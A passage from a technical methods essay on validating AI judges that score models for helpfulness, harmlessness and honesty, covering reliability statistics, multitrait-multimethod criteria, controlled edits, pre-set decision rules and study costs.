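- The system should matter more than the auditor or the judge. The three had partial η² values of 0.52, 0.28 and 0.25. Partial η² divides an effect's variance by itself plus the unexplained variance, so the values can add up to more than 1.
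- The scores should settle as runs accumulate. For ordinary models, the average distance from the ten-run mean fell from 8.3 points out of 100 with one run to 0.9 with nine.

The first requirement is worth copying, and the cautious and permissive versions of each model make it possible here. The evidence for the other two is weaker than it looks. The variance model had no term for a judge favouring a particular system, which is what distorts comparisons. The nine runs were all among the ten, so their average could hardly differ from the ten-run mean. If single runs are as variable as the 8.3 implies, the average of ten new runs would typically be nearly 3 points from the long-run score.

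A judge that measures only how willing a system sounds could also meet all three requirements, since abliteration mainly changes whether a model refuses. Gautam and colleagues say that their test doesn't show that the scores reflect real-world safety.

### Reliability

The main analysis starts with two kinds of reliability. The repeated runs show how much a judge's scores vary when nothing else changes. Splitting the requests into random halves and correlating the systems' scores between the halves shows whether 60 requests are enough.

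Other reliability statistics need only one set of verdicts. Zhu tested three of them on science answers whose correct checklist verdicts were known, calculating each statistic once from the judge's verdicts and once from the correct ones. The pass mark was five items out of ten.

| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Error-free verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail decisions that were correct | 0.928 | 1.000 |
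| KR-20 | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | 0.812 | 0.781 |

The judge scores higher than an error-free grader on two of the statistics. KR-20 measures whether the checklist items rank the answers consistently. The dependability index compares squared distances from the pass mark, and Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer that passes would still pass with a different sample of checklist items. All three depend heavily on the answers and the checklist.

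The KR-20 values were nearly equal partly by coincidence. If the judge's errors had been scattered at random, the coefficient would have averaged 0.470, but the errors were concentrated in certain questions and answers, which raised it to 0.522.

Zhu proposes reporting any such coefficient beside its error-free value, which the automatic checks make possible here. The judge's error rates in each direction are more informative. Zhu's judge marked 10.4% of missing items as present and only 0.1% of present items as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so an evaluator would know which lines to rewrite.

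The evaluator also has to decide in advance how to treat unreadable verdicts. Thirty of Zhu's 210 answers had unreadable verdicts, and counting these as wrong lowers the judge's accuracy from 0.928 to 0.795.

### The matrix criteria

Next, the evaluator calculates the correlations among all 15 scores and applies Campbell and Fiske's first three criteria. With three traits, the evaluator can also test the fourth.

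In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (November 2026), Zhang, Tan and colleagues applied the first three criteria in full to AI models that imitate people. They had four models play 75 well-known people and fictional characters, and measured six personality traits, such as assertiveness, by three methods. Each model filled in a questionnaire in character, chose between actions in multiple-choice situations with fixed scores, and wrote free answers that an AI judge scored.

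They described each character in five ways and used four models, which gave 20 combinations. In each combination, they tested six traits across three pairs of methods, which made 18 tests per combination and 360 in total.

| Criterion | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| Same trait, different methods: correlation significantly above zero | 99% |
| Higher than when both trait and method differ | 79% |
| Higher than for different traits by the same method | 71% |
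| All three | 68% |

Nearly a third of the tests failed on discrimination, which the 99% for convergence alone would have hidden. The failures were concentrated in certain traits: respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination passed the third criterion only 18% of the time. On two sets of personas drawn from real users' chats, 75% and 63% of tests passed all three criteria. An evaluator of alignment scores should report results for each trait, because one overall pass rate could hide a complete failure on honesty.

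The 360 tests aren't independent, because the same 75 characters appear in all 20 combinations. More importantly, one model produced all the answers for a given character. If those answers reflect a fixed impression of how creative Sheldon Cooper is, that impression will raise the correlations between all three methods, whether or not it is right. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule this out. The proposed design has the same weakness wherever people and judges share an impression, which is why it includes the automatic checks.

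Pass rates also ignore how narrowly a criterion passes or fails. In the earlier worked matrix, the third criterion failed by 0.08 (0.40 against 0.48). By the standard large-sample formula, an evaluator would need about 1,600 systems for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, but about 50 to detect the method share of 0.40, which is the difference between 0.48 and 0.08. The design should therefore rely on the estimated method share and use the third criterion only descriptively.

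Even 60 systems may be too few, because three versions of one model carry less information than three unrelated models. Averaging over six judges helps a little. The study could detect a large method share but would probably miss a small one.

### The factor model and variance components

The factor model can use the automatic checks as the reference method and leave them without a method factor. If people and AI judges share a rating habit, it then appears as a correlation between their method factors instead of raising the share of variance attributed to the trait. Ratings alone couldn't separate the shared habit from the trait.

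This approach depends on the quality of the checks. If people rightly notice a problem that the checks miss, such as code that passes its tests but is impossible to maintain, the model will treat what they noticed as method variance. The model would also have 51 parameters, which is a lot for 60 systems. If the fitted model has negative variances, the evaluator should discard it and rely on the simpler subtraction of correlations.

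The variance components then show how much of the disagreement comes from the judge and how much from the wording. The interactions with the system matter most, because they set the single-judge ceiling and can change a ranking. These should include the interaction between system and model family. When Anand used open-weight judges and adjusted for how they used the scale, judges from different families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. The evaluator should report components in points as well as percentages, because percentages can't be compared across studies.

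### Responses to the edits

For each judge, the evaluator tabulates how much, and in which direction, each edit changed each trait's score. The judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested changed its verdict as intended in 37.7% of pairs and in the opposite direction in another 17.8%, so counting every change as sensitivity would give 55.5%.

As Chen and colleagues insist, the evaluator should interpret a judge's sensitivity only if the judge mostly ignores irrelevant edits.

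The edits and the correlations can check each other. Take the judge from the earlier baking example, which based each score 80% on the intended trait and 20% on the other. If the two traits were unrelated, equally variable and free of random error, its scores for them would correlate at

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.47

If such a judge's scores for unrelated traits correlated at 0.70, halo between the traits couldn't fully explain the correlation. The judge would probably also be rewarding something else in both scores, and the edit that only adds length would show whether it was length.

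### What each view predicts

| View | Predicted result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people is enough | The judges that agree best with people also agree best with the automatic checks | Judges agree closely with people but poorly with the checks |
| Scores must be split statistically | Removing the method factors brings judges' scores closer to the checks | Removing them makes no difference |
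| Only controlled edits show what a judge measures | Responses to edits predict which systems a judge overrates | Judges that react strongly to added length don't overrate systems that write long answers |
| The traits must be defined first | Changing the definition of helpfulness changes its correlation with harmlessness more than changing the judge does | Judges disagree just as much when they share a definition |

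The last three predictions are compatible. The first conflicts with the second if people and judges share habits, because the judges closest to people would then have the most shared method variance.

The views also imply different choices of judge. An evaluator could rank the six judges by agreement with people, by trait share and by response to edits, then test which ranking best predicts agreement with the checks on new requests. With only six judges, however, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the comparison is best treated as exploratory unless several teams pool their results.

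### Rules fixed in advance

Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting any essay scores, then reported the two hypotheses that failed. One was that adjusting for severity would reverse the accuracy ranking of some pair of judges. With 66 pairs, some reversals will happen by chance, so Sunkavalli shuffled the data to find how large the biggest chance reversal would be. The largest real reversal was 0.029, below the resulting threshold of 0.107.

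A rule with only two outcomes is risky. In the same study, the halo comparison narrowly passed, but a second analysis reversed the result. The rules below therefore allow an undecided result. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but the evaluator has to choose them before seeing the scores.

1. If more than 2% of a judge's verdicts are unreadable, or two runs share a response identifier, fix the problem and collect the scores again.
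2. If a judge doesn't rate the cautious version as more harmless than the permissive one for at least 18 of the 20 models, don't use its harmlessness scores.
3. If a judge's trait share exceeds its method share and the 95% interval for the difference is entirely above zero, report its scores for the three traits separately. If the interval is entirely below zero, report a single overall score. Otherwise, call the result undecided.
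4. If the two families of judges agree with each other more than with the checks, after correction for reliability and with an interval that excludes zero, don't count agreement between them as evidence about the trait.
5. If a judge keeps its verdict after fewer than 90% of the edits that only add length, don't interpret its responses to the other edits.
6. Claim that two correlations are the same only if the whole interval for their difference lies between −0.10 and +0.10. A non-significant difference isn't enough.

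The fourth rule needs care because judges' agreement with each other may also come from detecting something the checks miss. The evaluator should therefore read a sample of the answers on which judges and checks disagree.

Most papers omit details that a reader would need to judge such a study. Anand examined 227 papers that used AI judges to compare systems, and found that only 45.8% reported any uncertainty and only 38.8% gave the exact version of the judge. To address such gaps, *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions on five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, a pilot stage, the final grading procedure and the evaluation of the judge itself. Researchers are asked whether the concept should be evaluated at all, and to report prompts, model versions, costs and the results of set-ups they tried and dropped.

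The pilot can reveal an ambiguous definition before the evaluator pays for the full study. None of the 45 questions directly tests whether scores for different criteria are distinct, so the evaluator should also publish the full matrix.

### Costs and a smaller version

The six AI judges would make about 206,000 calls:

| Part of the study | What the judges grade | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Main scores | 4,320 answers, three traits | 77,760 |
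| Second definition of helpfulness | 2,160 answers to dangerous requests | 12,960 |
| Eight more wordings | 600 answers, three traits | 86,400 |
| Two more runs | The same 600 answers | 21,600 |
| Edits | 400 edited answers, three traits | 7,200 |
| **Total** | | **205,920** |

This study would not need an unusually large number of calls. Zhang and colleagues made about 1.24 million for the persona study. At $0.003 per task, the cost of the judge in *L2-Bench*, judging for this study would cost about $620, though the logs make these answers longer and could multiply that several times. Running the systems and training the reward models would cost extra.

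Human raters would cost more. Two people would rate every system's answers to 18 requests on all three traits, and would also rate helpfulness under the second definition for the nine dangerous requests. That makes 7,560 ratings, or about 250 hours at two minutes each. Having three people check the edits would add 40 hours. At $40 an hour, the total is about $11,600.

Two ratings of each of 18 answers may still be too few. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, people gave about as many ratings per trait, with roughly three for each of 12 answers per model, and the reliability for responsiveness was only 0.47. Trained raters should be more reliable than the online volunteers in that study, but the pilot needs to confirm this.

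A small team should keep the edits but drop the correlations between systems, which are worthless with only a handful of systems. It could use two judges from different families to score answers from an open model and its abliterated copy, plus a second set of answers from the open model. With 60 requests, that makes 180 answers. Editing the open model's first 60 answers in four ways adds 240 more. Scoring all 420 for three traits with both judges takes 2,520 calls, which would cost less than $10 at the same price. Three people would need about 24 hours to check the edits.

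This version can show whether a judge reacts to the right changes, whether one trait affects the score for another, and whether length raises scores. It can't measure how much of the difference between systems comes from the method.

A team that can't send its data to outside companies could run the judges on its own computers, but very small models are risky. Gautam and colleagues compared local judges with GPT-5 on conversations it had placed in the two most severe categories. A judge with 4 billion parameters rated 44% of them as low-severity or acceptable. Judges with 35 billion and 122 billion parameters gave those ratings to about 10%, and GPT-5 gave them to 4% when it graded the conversations again.
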